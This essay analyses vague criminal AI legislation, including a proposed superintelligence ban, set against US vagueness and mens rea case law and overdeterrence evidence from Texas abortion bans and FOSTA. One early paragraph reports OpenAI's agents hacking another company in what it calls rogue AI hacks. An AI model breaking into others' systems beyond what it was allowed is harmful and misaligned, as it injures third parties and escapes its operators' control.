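Supporters of immediate bans object that careful rules will arrive too late. Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but its audit and transparency reporting duties do not begin until January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. De Boer reported in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California's register of AI auditors need not be fully running until January 2029. Hashim quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. One commenter on Hernandez's post preferred to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improved, partly because the industry might become harder to regulate.

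This is a good reason not to wait for a complete rulebook, but a weaker reason to start with vague wording, since legislators can enact a computing threshold at once and refine it later. A broad ban that officials narrow over time would also do less damage if the early penalties were mild.

Precise thresholds invite evasion. Hernandez predicted that AI companies' lawyers would find legal ways around a computing threshold, as multinationals do with taxes. A developer could stay under 10²⁶ operations by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by using more computing power when the model answers questions. Another reader of her post cited the American ban on assault weapons, which clearly listed the banned models and features but did not track danger closely, since it left equally powerful hunting rifles legal.

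Legislators can add a clause against circumvention, as Sanders and Casar do, but "circumvent" is itself a standard, so honest developers working just below the threshold would again face uncertainty. A regulator that can update the threshold every year would avoid some of this problem, provided it gives notice before each new threshold applies.

The fines may also be too small to matter. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. That amount may still be enough to enforce a duty to publish a safety plan, because a missing plan is easy to notice and writing one costs less than the fine. New York has also improved the odds of detection. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general set up a dedicated enforcement team in November.

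Hiding an incident is more tempting. Suppose a company expects that reporting one would reduce its market value by $1 billion, and sees a 10 percent chance that the state will find out if it stays silent. Its expected fine would be $100,000 in New York and only $150 million even on the EU's scale. The fine would have to be $10 billion to make silence unprofitable.

Some incidents may not trigger a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July. The law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the one Newsom vetoed in 2024.

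Large fines and prison terms could still be appropriate for conduct that is easy to recognise. Federal law already allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency. A manager who signs a report denying an incident she knows took place can recognise the offence without having to interpret a vague word like "greatly", and honest developers have little reason to fear such a law.

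## Whether courts would narrow an unclear criminal law

Most criminal laws are harder to apply than the ban on lying to a federal agency, and American judges have been limiting the vague ones for a century. They can strike down an offence, read its words narrowly or require stronger proof of a guilty mind. If they reliably did one of these with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, its loose wording would do much less damage. The researcher with the debugging tool could go ahead, trusting a court to read "greatly accelerate" sensibly.

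### Fair notice from Connally to Johnson

Courts interpret the Constitution's guarantee of due process to require that a criminal law be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least the current rate of wages in the locality. Contractors who paid less could go to jail, but employers in the same area paid different wages, and nobody could say how far a "locality" extended. The Court reasoned that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at" the law's meaning.

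Later decisions added a second objection, that a vague law lets police, prosecutors and juries decide for themselves what is a crime. The Supreme Court raised both objections in Johnson v. United States (2015). A federal law raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply this clause, judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit a given crime and estimate how dangerous that would be. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases before it held the clause void in Johnson.

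Two of the Court's remarks in Johnson bear on AI. The Court said a vague provision can be void even if some conduct plainly falls within it. It also objected to estimating the risk of an imagined case, but it did not doubt laws that require a jury to decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

### Why criminal laws face a stricter test

How clear a law must be depends on what it regulates and how it punishes. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), which concerned an Illinois shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories. The village passed an ordinance that required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and fined violators $10 to $500 a day. When the shop's owner asked which items the ordinance covered, the village attorney advised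 him to clear a section of the store "for his protection". The owner removed pipes and rolling papers, but also key chains, earrings and glove stretchers. The shop then sued before anyone had prosecuted it.

The shop lost, but the Court explained when it would demand more clarity. It tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because "the consequences of imprecision are qualitatively less severe". A company that misreads a civil rule normally loses money, while a convicted person can spend years in prison and keep a criminal record. The Court is also more lenient with economic regulation, since businesses can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means. Requiring proof of a guilty mind also makes vagueness less of a problem, because it protects some people who didn't realize they were breaking the law.

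The village's penalties were nominally civil, but it conceded that they were close to criminal. The Court therefore applied a stricter test, and the ordinance still met it. The shop sold roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and the village's guidelines named them. Someone whose own conduct a law clearly covers usually cannot challenge it for being unclear about other people's conduct.

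Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, called these categories blunt and noted that even the stricter review hardly amounts to a strong presumption against a law. The categories also conflict when applied to the AI bill. Its 20-year sentences are a reason for strict review, but it mostly regulates businesses and requires at least recklessness, which are both reasons for more lenient review.

The U.S. Supreme Court has been less forgiving of unclear criminal laws that have no mental-state requirement. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the challengers attacked a loitering ordinance as a whole, not just particular arrests. Three justices thought this was appropriate, partly because the ordinance was a criminal law with no such requirement and did not simply regulate business.

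### The two overdeterrence cases

Judges can also make an offence harder to prove without changing its wording. The Supreme Court has twice done this, partly to avoid what it called "overdeterrence."

In the 1960s and early 1970s, American makers of gypsum board, a material for interior walls, would phone a rival to check when a customer claimed that the rival had offered a discount. The government charged six companies and ten of their officials with fixing prices. The defendants replied that they were trying to comply with another law, which let a seller cut its price for one customer only if it was matching a competitor's offer. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had affected prices, the law presumed that the defendants had intended that effect, and the jury convicted them.

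In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with an appeals court that convictions under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, could not stand. The Act bans restraints of trade in very general words, and exchanging prices sometimes makes a market more competitive. The Court wrote that punishing managers regardless of intent "holds out the distinct possibility of overdeterrence", because cautious managers would avoid useful conduct that was close to illegal. It therefore required prosecutors to prove at least that a defendant knew the likely effect on prices. The Court thought recklessness and negligence "have no place" as standards for business decisions of this kind.

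*Gypsum* would help the researcher less than this language suggests. The defendants had to know how the calls would affect the market, but they didn't have to know the calls were illegal. The Court thought requiring a conscious desire to break the law would burden prosecutors too much. If the researcher knows that her tool makes research 30 percent faster, she has the same kind of knowledge about the effects of her actions.

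The second case concerned doctors who prescribed opioids. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized". A regulation authorises prescriptions issued for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of practice. Juries convicted Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn of prescribing outside those limits. Ruan's jury could convict him for falling short of an objective standard of medical practice, regardless of what he believed, and he received more than 20 years in prison, according to publicdefenders.us.

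The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both judgments in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). It held that once a doctor produces some evidence that a prescription was authorised, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew it was unauthorised or intended it to be. The Court rejected the government's proposed standard, based on what a reasonable doctor would honestly have tried to do, because it would make guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical doctor. It also rejected the warning that bad doctors would avoid conviction by claiming eccentric views about medicine.

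The justices relied on *Gypsum* for the point that forbidden and acceptable conduct were hard to tell apart. The opinion described overdeterrence as punishing "acceptable and beneficial conduct" just inside the legal line (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2022). It also cited the vague regulation and the severe penalties. All nine justices agreed that the judgments could not stand, though three gave different reasons.

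*Ruan* goes further than the earlier case, which matters to the researcher. Whether a prescription is authorised is partly a legal question, so a doctor who sincerely misunderstands the limits may not be guilty. But both decisions interpret statutes by presuming that Congress wants proof of a guilty mind, and Congress can usually override that presumption in the text of a law.

### Managers who did not know

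For food and drugs, the Court has accepted convictions without proof of knowledge. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), it upheld the conviction of the president of a small company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled drugs, though nobody showed that he knew about the shipments. In United States v. Park (1975), the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was charged after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The Court held that managers can be guilty if they had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to do so, but that a manager who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

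Neither man went to prison, but two egg producers later did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 from eggs contaminated with salmonella, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company. Jack DeCoster owned the company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison.

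Writing for a divided appeals court in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*, Judge Murphy (2016) upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences. Inspectors had found rodents in the barns and manure piled to the rafters, and the DeCosters had kept selling untested eggs even though their hens and barns had repeatedly tested positive. Murphy concluded that the DeCosters were negligent, so the court was not jailing blameless people. Judge Gruender's separate opinion read *Park* as requiring negligence before a manager can go to prison for a subordinate's act.

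Food and drug law gets this treatment partly because customers cannot protect themselves. A shopper cannot see salmonella in an egg, but the producer can inspect the barn. Bad food can also injure thousands of people before anyone can prove what an executive knew. A footnote in *Gypsum* adds an economic reason. If strict liability makes food producers excessively cautious, consumers get cleaner food, which was the law's purpose. But if it makes manufacturers excessively cautious about competition law, they may give up conduct that lowers prices.

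The punishments are also much smaller. Murphy wrote that an offence without a mental element can satisfy due process if its penalty is "relatively small", the conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation and Congress intended the rule. A one-year maximum met the first condition, and Murphy contrasted it with a two-year maximum for a felony that another appeals court had found too large.

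| Case or bill | State of mind required | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich | None | Fine and probation |
| Park | None, but the manager needed the power to prevent the violation | $250 fine |
| DeCoster | No knowledge, though the court found negligence | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Gypsum | Knowledge of the probable effect on prices | Convictions reversed |
| Ruan | Knowledge or intent that the prescription was unauthorised | Sentence of more than 20 years, with the judgment set aside |
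| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

Supporters of the AI bill could argue that AI is more like eggs than gypsum board, since the public cannot inspect a model and the supporters want excessive caution. That argument is persuasive for work on superintelligence but weaker for related work, because Casar wants medical AI and other lawful systems to continue. Even if a court accepted the comparison, a 20-year maximum sentence is far too long for the food and drug cases to justify without proof of a guilty mind.

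### How the AI bill's wording might fare

No court has interpreted the bill, so any view of its chances is a prediction from these cases.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if it is a separate test. A jury would have to decide whether a present-day advance might one day contribute to a machine that nobody has built. This would require guesswork like that in Johnson, and experts would disagree at least as much as judges did about what an ordinary burglary involves. A court could avoid the problem by treating the list of six traits as complete. Judges usually prefer to save a statute if its words allow it. In Skilling v. United States (2010), for example, the Supreme Court limited a vague law on "honest services" fraud to bribes and kickbacks.

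The phrase "greatly accelerate" is more defensible. It concerns the capacity of a real system, which experts can at least try to measure. Criminal laws also often use words of degree. Senator Sherman admitted in 1890 that he could not define the exact line between lawful and unlawful business combinations and would leave it to the courts. The Supreme Court held in 1913 that this imprecision did not prevent criminal prosecutions under the Sherman Act, although *Criminal Enforcement of Section 2* calls the Act "somewhat problematic as a criminal law".

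A large AI company would have a weak argument that the phrase is void for everyone. If its models have doubled the speed of its research, a judge could find that they plainly have the trait, just as the shop in *Hoffman Estates* was found to plainly sell drug equipment. That finding would count less against the company under *Johnson*, because a law can be void even if it clearly covers some cases. The researcher has a better argument about her own tool, since the bill as quoted doesn't specify how large an acceleration counts or what to compare it with.

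Even a judge who agreed with her could not set a numerical threshold. The court might rule that a 30 percent speedup does not count as "greatly", and another court might later convict someone whose system tripled the speed of research. A developer whose tool makes research 80 percent faster would still not know whether it was breaking the law. Because judges settle individual cases, it can take many cases to establish a threshold that a regulator could set in one rule.

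The lack of a regulator at the start also weakens the case for judging the law leniently. In *Hoffman Estates*, the shop could have asked the village for an official interpretation, and the Court thought administrative rules might clear up any remaining ambiguity. Nobody could ask the Department of Artificial Intelligence before it opened. The phrase "greatly accelerate" may therefore be most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge in the first months, and easier to defend once the department has published guidance.

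The recklessness requirement would probably survive as written. The Constitution does not generally require intent, and recklessness is much more culpable than the negligence in the *DeCoster* case. In *Gypsum*, the justices had to supply a state of mind because the Sherman Act mentioned none, so their argument for excluding recklessness is unlikely to prevail over a statute that expressly includes it.

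A harder question is what the defendant must be reckless about. A court could require recklessness only about facts, such as how much the tool speeds up research. Or it could follow *Ruan* and ask whether she consciously ignored a substantial risk that the ban covered the tool. The second reading would do little to protect her, because she took care to ask a lawyer and learned of the risk when the lawyer could not tell her whether the tool was covered.

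If prosecutors could prove in eight cases out of ten that she knew about the legal risk, her chance of punishment would fall only from 3 percent to 2.4 percent. Her expected sanction would be $240,000, so she would still drop a project worth $200,000 to her.

*Ruan* would fit the charter system better. A company that builds advanced AI outside the limits of its charter is much like a doctor who prescribes outside the limits of a licence. If the charter's limits were vague and Congress had written "knowingly" into the statute, a court might well require proof that the company knew it had exceeded them.

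### Why the answer usually comes late

Courts generally explain a criminal law after prosecutors have charged someone under it. The government began investigating the gypsum industry in 1966, charged the companies in 1973 and learned in 1978 what it had to prove. Nine of the 16 defendants had pleaded no contest before the trial, and the judge sentenced them before the courts settled that question. Most federal cases end in plea bargains. A defendant who faces 20 years at trial may accept two, and then no appeals court decides what the disputed word means.

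Doctors waited longer for the Supreme Court to settle what mental state prosecutors must prove to convict them for prescribing. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970, and the Court answered the question 52 years later in Ruan v. United States. By then, Ruan had spent about five years in prison. Another doctor, Joel Smithers, had been sentenced to 40 years on 861 counts before that ruling, as Judge Gregory recounted in Smithers's appeal. The appeals court ordered a new trial for Smithers.

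The legal scholar Abbe Gluck thought the ruling should ease doctors' fears, and the journalist James Romoser reported four months later that it was already changing the government's response to overprescribing. But Rothstein, Dyche and Irzyk (2023), in *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid “Ruan” in the Supreme Court*, still described fear of prosecution as a major reason many patients with chronic pain struggled to get appropriate treatment. A ruling can immediately change what prosecutors must prove, but doctors who have stopped prescribing may not start again.

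Severe penalties can also delay a ruling that would narrow the law. If every cautious company abandons log readers and debugging tools, prosecutors have no case to bring, so judges have no chance to interpret the law. A company that took the risk and won would also make these tools safer for its competitors to use, but only its own staff would have risked prison, so most companies would rather wait for another to go first.

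A challenger can instead sue before the law is enforced. In Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to criticise members of Congress but feared being penalised under an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns, so it sued. A state panel had already found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed. To sue before enforcement, a challenger must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of prosecution.

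An AI company could probably meet this test if it described a specific project and the Justice Department refused to rule out charges. A developer that wanted to publish research or model weights might also claim that the ban restricted its speech, which would call for stricter review. The researcher would find the test harder to meet because she would have to put a detailed account of a possibly criminal project on the public record, and a judge could still find the threat too speculative if prosecutors had never brought a case over a debugging tool.

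A company that gets into court can still wait years for an answer. The shop in *Hoffman Estates* sued in May 1978, lost in the trial court, won on appeal and lost in the Supreme Court in March 1982. The justices would not assume that officials would enforce the ordinance unfairly, although the village's own officials had disagreed about what it covered. A judge can suspend a law while a case continues, but since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) federal judges have generally had to limit such orders to the people who sued. Other companies might still be subject to the law unless they joined the case or formed a class.

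Prosecutors could clarify the law faster than judges. In 1955 a committee appointed by the attorney general advised bringing criminal charges under the Sherman Act "only where the law is clear" and the offence flagrant, and the Justice Department issued similar guidelines. Such guidelines are easy to withdraw, so they give limited assurance to a company planning a five-year project. The department's antitrust lawyers also answer companies' written questions about planned conduct. They reserve the right to change their minds, but say they have never brought criminal charges against a company that received a favourable answer after disclosing everything. Congress could require the same service for AI from the day a ban took effect, using lawyers the government already employs.

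## What doctors and websites did when threatened with prison

When a new law is unclear, a company has to decide whether to keep operating before a court or prosecutor explains it. Texas doctors faced this choice after the state banned most abortions, as did American websites after Congress passed a law on online prostitution in 2018. Both groups risked long prison terms, and both gave up some work that the law probably allowed. Legislators had also allowed private lawsuits in both cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution came from fear of prison.

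### The two Texas bans

Texas adopted two abortion bans in 2021. The Heartbeat Act (Senate Bill 8) took effect on September 1, 2021, and prohibits abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks. It has no criminal penalty, but private citizens can sue anyone who performs or helps with an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000. The Human Life Protection Act took effect on August 25, 2022, two months after the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. It bans abortion at every stage of pregnancy. A doctor who breaks it faces up to life in prison, a civil penalty of at least $100,000 and the loss of her licence.

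Both laws make an exception for emergencies. The criminal law's exception requires a "life-threatening physical condition" that puts the woman at risk of death or of serious damage to a major bodily function. In *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up*, an article for the Texas Medical Association, Ridge (2025) explained that doctors had to work with several statutes that used different wording and left terms undefined. They worried most about how ill a patient had to be before they could act.

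Suppose a woman's waters break at 17 weeks. The fetus is very unlikely to survive, and her risk of infection grows while she waits. Doctors would normally offer to end the pregnancy immediately. Under Texas law, ending it while the fetus still has a heartbeat is an abortion, which is legal only if her condition already counts as life-threatening.

The bans largely stopped elective abortions inside Texas. Texas Alliance for Life's *Texas Reported Abortions pre- & post-Dobbs* (2024), an anti-abortion group's table of state data, lists 2,595 elective abortions in June 2022, 67 in July and none from August onwards. Some Texans went to other states instead. Figures from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which also opposes abortion, imply that Texans had about 7,000 reported abortions out of state in 2024. Whether the bans overdeterred, though, depends on what happened to the emergency care that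 the exceptions allow.

### Evidence that doctors waited

Anjali Nambiar and her colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, published some of the first detailed evidence in 2022. They studied 28 women who came to two Dallas hospitals with severe complications early in pregnancy during the eight months after the civil law took effect. Only one baby survived. In 26 of the cases, the woman's waters had broken. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that hospital lawyers had advised doctors to intervene only if they could document severe infection or bleeding.

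Serious complications affected 57 percent of the 28 women. A later review, *Slow Harm After Dobbs v. Jackson Women’s Health Organization*, cited a rate of 33 percent from an earlier study of women in states without such laws who ended their pregnancies immediately. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent, and the comparison group came from other hospitals. The more important limitation here is that all 28 women were treated before the 2022 law threatened doctors with life in prison, so the study mostly measures how hospitals responded to the threat of lawsuits.

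In 2025, ProPublica analyzed seven years of hospital records from across Texas. It looked at women who lost a pregnancy in the second trimester, before the fetus could have survived, and compared the 27 months before October 2021 with the 27 months after. The share of these women with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, according to ProPublica's account of its method. Texas has about 2,170 such hospital stays a year, so the increase amounts to roughly 80 extra cases over 27 months.

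The criminal law was in force for only the last 16 of those 27 months, and the analysis does not separate its effect from that of the civil law. The reporters relied on billing records, and hospitals may have started recording sepsis more often to show they were complying with the law. The closure of abortion clinics may also have changed which patients ended up in hospital.

Sepsis increased most among women whose fetus may still have had a heartbeat on arrival, as one would expect if doctors were waiting for the heartbeat to stop. Sepsis also increased among women whose fetus had already died, although treating them is not an abortion under Texas law. Doctors may have been afraid to provide even plainly legal care. Changes in record-keeping could also explain part of this increase.

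### The same law in Dallas and Houston

Doctors in Dallas and Houston faced the same laws and penalties, so comparing the two cities gives better evidence of the cause. After seeing Nambiar's results, lawyers for the two Dallas hospitals helped doctors draft wording for medical charts to explain why an abortion was necessary. One doctor summarised the lawyers' message as "We have your back." At Parkland, the county's public hospital, a doctor could then act once a second doctor had agreed and hospital leaders had been told.

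Most large hospital groups in Houston either advised doctors against intervening until there was a serious infection or left the decision to them without promising legal support. One senior doctor there recalled that her department chair feared the hospital could lose tens of millions of dollars in state funding. ProPublica found no report of the state withdrawing money from any hospital over its abortion policy.

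Sepsis rose by 29 percent around Dallas and by 63 percent around Houston. The difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that a hospital's interpretation of the law had a large effect on patients. The two regions differ in other ways, and some patients moved between hospitals after being refused treatment. The reporters also learned about the policies from interviews with 22 doctors, many of them anonymous.

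Doctors at UTHealth Houston reviewed the charts of their own patients at three hospitals, women whose waters had broken before 22 weeks (Ghafir, Fahl and colleagues, 2025, *The Frequency and Severity of Complications after Previable PROM in Texas*). Charts are usually more reliable than billing codes. According to ProPublica, the rate of sepsis tripled once those hospitals stopped offering to end such pregnancies. The study ran until March 2023, so it too combines a year of the civil law with several months of the criminal one.

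Some newer research measures the effect of the ban itself. *Maternal Morbidity With Expectant Management of Life-Limiting Fetal Conditions* compared patients at UT Southwestern before and after the laws changed, but Texas does prohibit abortion for a fatal fetal condition if the mother's life is not in danger. Alison Gemmill and colleagues estimated in *US Abortion Bans and Infant Mortality* (2025) that infant deaths in 14 states were about 6 percent higher than expected after bans took effect, with a larger increase for babies with birth defects. Those deaths are a result of the prohibition and are little evidence of whether doctors also refused legal care.

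### Was the care legal all along?

Defenders of the Texas laws say that doctors could always treat these emergencies. The Texas Supreme Court largely agreed in *State of Texas v. Zurawski* (2024). Amanda Zurawski's waters had broken at 17 weeks, her doctors refused to act while the fetus had a heartbeat, and she went into septic shock three days later. The court held that the risk to a woman's life does not have to be imminent and that doctors can end a pregnancy in cases like hers. It wrote that a doctor is "simply wrong" to tell a patient with a life-threatening complication that the law forbids an abortion.

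The court also put the burden of proof on the state, which has to show that no reasonable doctor would have thought the exception applied. It rejected the plaintiffs' request to protect any doctor who acted in good faith, arguing that a good-faith standard would let prosecutors question a doctor's views on abortion instead of the medical facts. The plaintiffs had not claimed that the law was unconstitutionally vague, so the court did not decide that question.

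Even the state's expert witness accepted that many doctors misunderstood the law and that patients had received worse care as a result, but she testified that "It is not the law's fault". In Reporting Texas' *New Texas Abortion Guidance Aims to Clarify the Law* (2026), Amy O'Donnell of Texas Alliance for Life also acknowledged that some women had not received care that the law allowed. Ingrid Skop of the Charlotte Lozier Institute blamed "intentional media misinformation" for the early confusion, according to the institute's *Data shows Texas doctors perform abortions to save life of the mother*.

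This defence of the laws strengthens the evidence of overdeterrence, because it means the care doctors withheld was lawful. The remaining dispute is about why they withheld it. Misinformation is a plausible contributor, but hospital lawyers had read the statutes themselves and still told doctors to wait.

Texas gave doctors some reason for caution. In 2023 Damla Karsan, a Houston doctor, persuaded a trial judge to let her perform an abortion for Kate Cox, whose fetus had a fatal condition. Attorney General Ken Paxton warned three hospitals that the order "will not insulate you" from prosecution, and the Texas Supreme Court later overturned it. Local prosecutors in Texas decide whether to bring criminal charges, and they do not have to follow a trial judge's reading of the law in someone else's case.

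### Clearer rules with the same penalties

Texas has clarified its exception several times without reducing the maximum sentence, so it is a rough test of whether clarity is enough. In 2023 legislators gave doctors a specific legal defence for cases in which a woman's waters break too early. *Zurawski* confirmed in May 2024 that the exception covers these cases, and the state medical board issued short guidance that year.

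Many Houston hospitals still did not change their advice. In February 2025 Brooklyn Leonard, who was 14 weeks pregnant, went to one of them after her waters had broken, the situation the court had addressed nine months earlier. A doctor there wrote in her chart that it was not legal to intervene "because her fetus has a heartbeat". Leonard visited three hospitals over five days before a doctor treated her.

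Legislators went further with Senate Bill 31, the Life of the Mother Act, which took effect on June 20, 2025. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the act gives the main abortion statutes a common definition of an emergency. It also writes into law that the danger need not be imminent and that the state bears the burden of proof in line with *Zurawski*. Doctors can now discuss a case with a lawyer or another doctor without risking a lawsuit for aiding an abortion. Doctors who provide obstetric care must take a course on the law, and the state bar must offer one to lawyers. The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ abortion bans are here to stay despite narrow clarification* (2025) concluded that the law had not meaningfully changed.

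The course for doctors, the Texas Medical Board's *Texas Abortion Law*, works through nine cases. In one, a woman's waters break at 18 weeks and she shows no sign of infection. The course tells doctors they have no legal reason to delay. It calls the risk of prosecution "extremely low" for those who follow the medical evidence and keep good records.

Doctors who reviewed the course for ProPublica thought it covered only the easiest cases. It has no example of a patient whose diabetes or high blood pressure makes pregnancy gradually more dangerous. One of them, Tony Ogburn, said he could list 100 situations that would still make a doctor hesitate. The reviewers also pointed out that the maximum sentence was still 99 years.

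The penalties for doing too little are much lighter. ProPublica reported that the medical board disciplined three doctors in late 2025 and early 2026 over the deaths of two pregnant women, ordering each doctor to take eight hours of courses. The board can fine doctors up to $5,000 or revoke a licence, and families can sue for malpractice. Even so, a doctor who cares only about her own legal risk would usually prefer to wait. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, argued, possibly correctly, that one of the three doctors had made a medical mistake and was not acting from fear of the law.

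State data show roughly how often doctors have used the exception. The averages below come from monthly and annual totals published by Texas Alliance for Life and the Lozier Institute.

| Period | Medically necessary abortions reported per month | Legal situation |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2022 | 2.3 | Civil law only |
| 2023 | 5.2 | Civil and criminal laws |
| 2024 | 6.5 | *Zurawski* decided in May |
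| January to April 2025 | 11.5 | Before Senate Bill 31 |

The increase in early 2025 came before Senate Bill 31, so the new law would not necessarily explain any later rise. Perhaps the increase began because ProPublica had reported several deaths in late 2024, or because hospitals were slowly adjusting to the court's ruling. Nobody knows how many women qualified for the exception. In 2023, about 1,000 women were in hospital losing a second-trimester pregnancy in which the fetus may still have had a heartbeat on arrival, and doctors reported 62 medically necessary abortions at any stage of pregnancy. Many of the 1,000 women were probably already in labour and did not need an abortion.

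According to Texas Alliance for Life (2025), no doctor had been prosecuted, sued or sanctioned for any of the 203 such abortions reported by April 2025. That record is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 1.5 percent per case. Doctors probably also chose the legally safest cases. If a doctor would pay $10 million to avoid a long sentence, even a 0.1 percent risk of one is equivalent to losing $10,000, probably more than she earns from the procedure.

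There is little evidence from after the new law took effect. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on Lynn Callaway, who says that two emergency rooms near Austin refused to give her drugs or surgery for a miscarriage in October 2025, although the first had found no cardiac activity. She developed an infection before her own doctor treated her. One hospital would not discuss the case, and the other said it would respond to her federal complaint. This is one patient's allegation, and it dates from before the medical board had finished its course.

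In *These Texas doctors want to make sure people know their abortion rights* (Aldridge, 2026), experts said it would take time to see whether the law saves lives. The state may not provide the answer. Its maternal mortality committee skipped deaths from 2022 and 2023, and its November 2026 report does not mention the bans, according to *Texas abortion bans led to deadly delays in care* (Novack, 2026).

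So far, clearer rules have not reliably restored the care while the penalty stayed the same. The experience in Dallas suggests that doctors respond more to an employer's promise to defend them than to clearer rules. It is too early to say that Senate Bill 31 has failed, since many doctors have until the end of 2026 to take the course.

### Websites after FOSTA

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law made it a crime to run a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the defendant facilitates the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that the site is contributing to sex trafficking.

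Website operators were unsure what "facilitate" covered. Running an advertisement for an escort was an obvious example, but it was less clear whether the word also covered running a forum where sex workers warned each other about violent clients, or a dating site that failed to spot coded offers of paid sex. The law required intent, but a prosecutor might try to infer it from an operator's knowledge of what users were doing.

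The Senate passed the bill on March 21, 2018. Within two days Craigslist, a site for classified ads, had closed its American personal ads, almost three weeks before President Trump signed the bill. The company said it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". The personal ads were free, and Craigslist made its money from other sections, such as job listings. Its decision closely resembles a large firm's decision to drop a small lawful project because a conviction would threaten the whole business.

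The same week, Reddit banned several forums about escorts and paid dating. Pounced.org, a small volunteer-run dating site for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), shut down because it could not afford to check every post. Craigslist also stopped carrying ads for therapeutic services, through which Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon, had found most of his clients.

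Some companies were much less worried. Facebook, which had supported the bill, announced a new dating service on May 1, less than three weeks after the president signed the bill. Facebook had thousands of moderators and expected to profit from the service, whereas Craigslist would have had to pay to moderate ads that earned it nothing.

These withdrawals are well documented, but nobody has measured how much lawful activity disappeared. The timing and Craigslist's explanation are good evidence that FOSTA caused that closure. The effect on users is harder to trace. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online, and about a third reported more violence from clients after the law passed. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative. The government also seized Backpage, the main site for sex ads, in the month FOSTA became law, which may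 have contributed to the violence. Selling sex is illegal in most of the country, so only some of the activity these workers lost was lawful.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had used the new crime FOSTA created in only one case in almost three years. Prosecutors told the office that they had already succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. They had used older laws against Backpage before FOSTA took effect. Supporters could reply that there were few prosecutions because the threat worked, but the office also found that some sites had moved abroad, where investigators had more trouble gathering evidence.

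Koszyk and other plaintiffs sued in June 2018. A judge dismissed the case, finding that none of them faced a credible threat of prosecution, but an appeals court revived it in 2020. In July 2023, the appeals court upheld the law in Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States but narrowly interpreted "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting prostitution. Under that interpretation, a site did not break the law by hosting general discussion or safety advice. Craigslist's personal ads had been gone for more than five years by then, and the site did not restore them after the ruling.

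### Prison or lawsuits?

FOSTA also weakened Section 230, a 1996 rule that protects websites from most legal claims over what their users post. Trafficking victims could now sue a site for knowingly benefiting from the crime, and state prosecutors could bring some charges. Victims don't need a prosecutor's approval to sue, so a company with many users might reasonably think lawsuits more likely than a federal indictment.

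Craigslist cited both criminal and civil liability when it closed its personal ads. Trafficking victims later sued companies including Reddit, Twitter and Salesforce, a business software company that had supplied Backpage. FOSTA also created a separate right to damages for the most serious version of the new crime, but the Government Accountability Office found only one claim under it, which a court had dismissed.

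Neither case isolates the effect of prison, because Texas doctors began to withhold care under the civil law and FOSTA introduced prison and civil liability together. The evidence that vague liability stops lawful work is stronger than the evidence that the threat of prison stops more of it than large damages would. Replacing prison with unlimited private lawsuits might produce much the same caution.

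### How far the two cases apply to AI companies

The Texas evidence applies best to individuals. A doctor, like the researcher with the debugging tool, gains little personally from one decision and could spend decades in prison for it. But the doctor has stronger reasons to go ahead, because she can see the patient and might be sued for doing nothing, while nobody would sue the researcher for abandoning the tool. If fear stops even doctors, it could stop engineers more easily.

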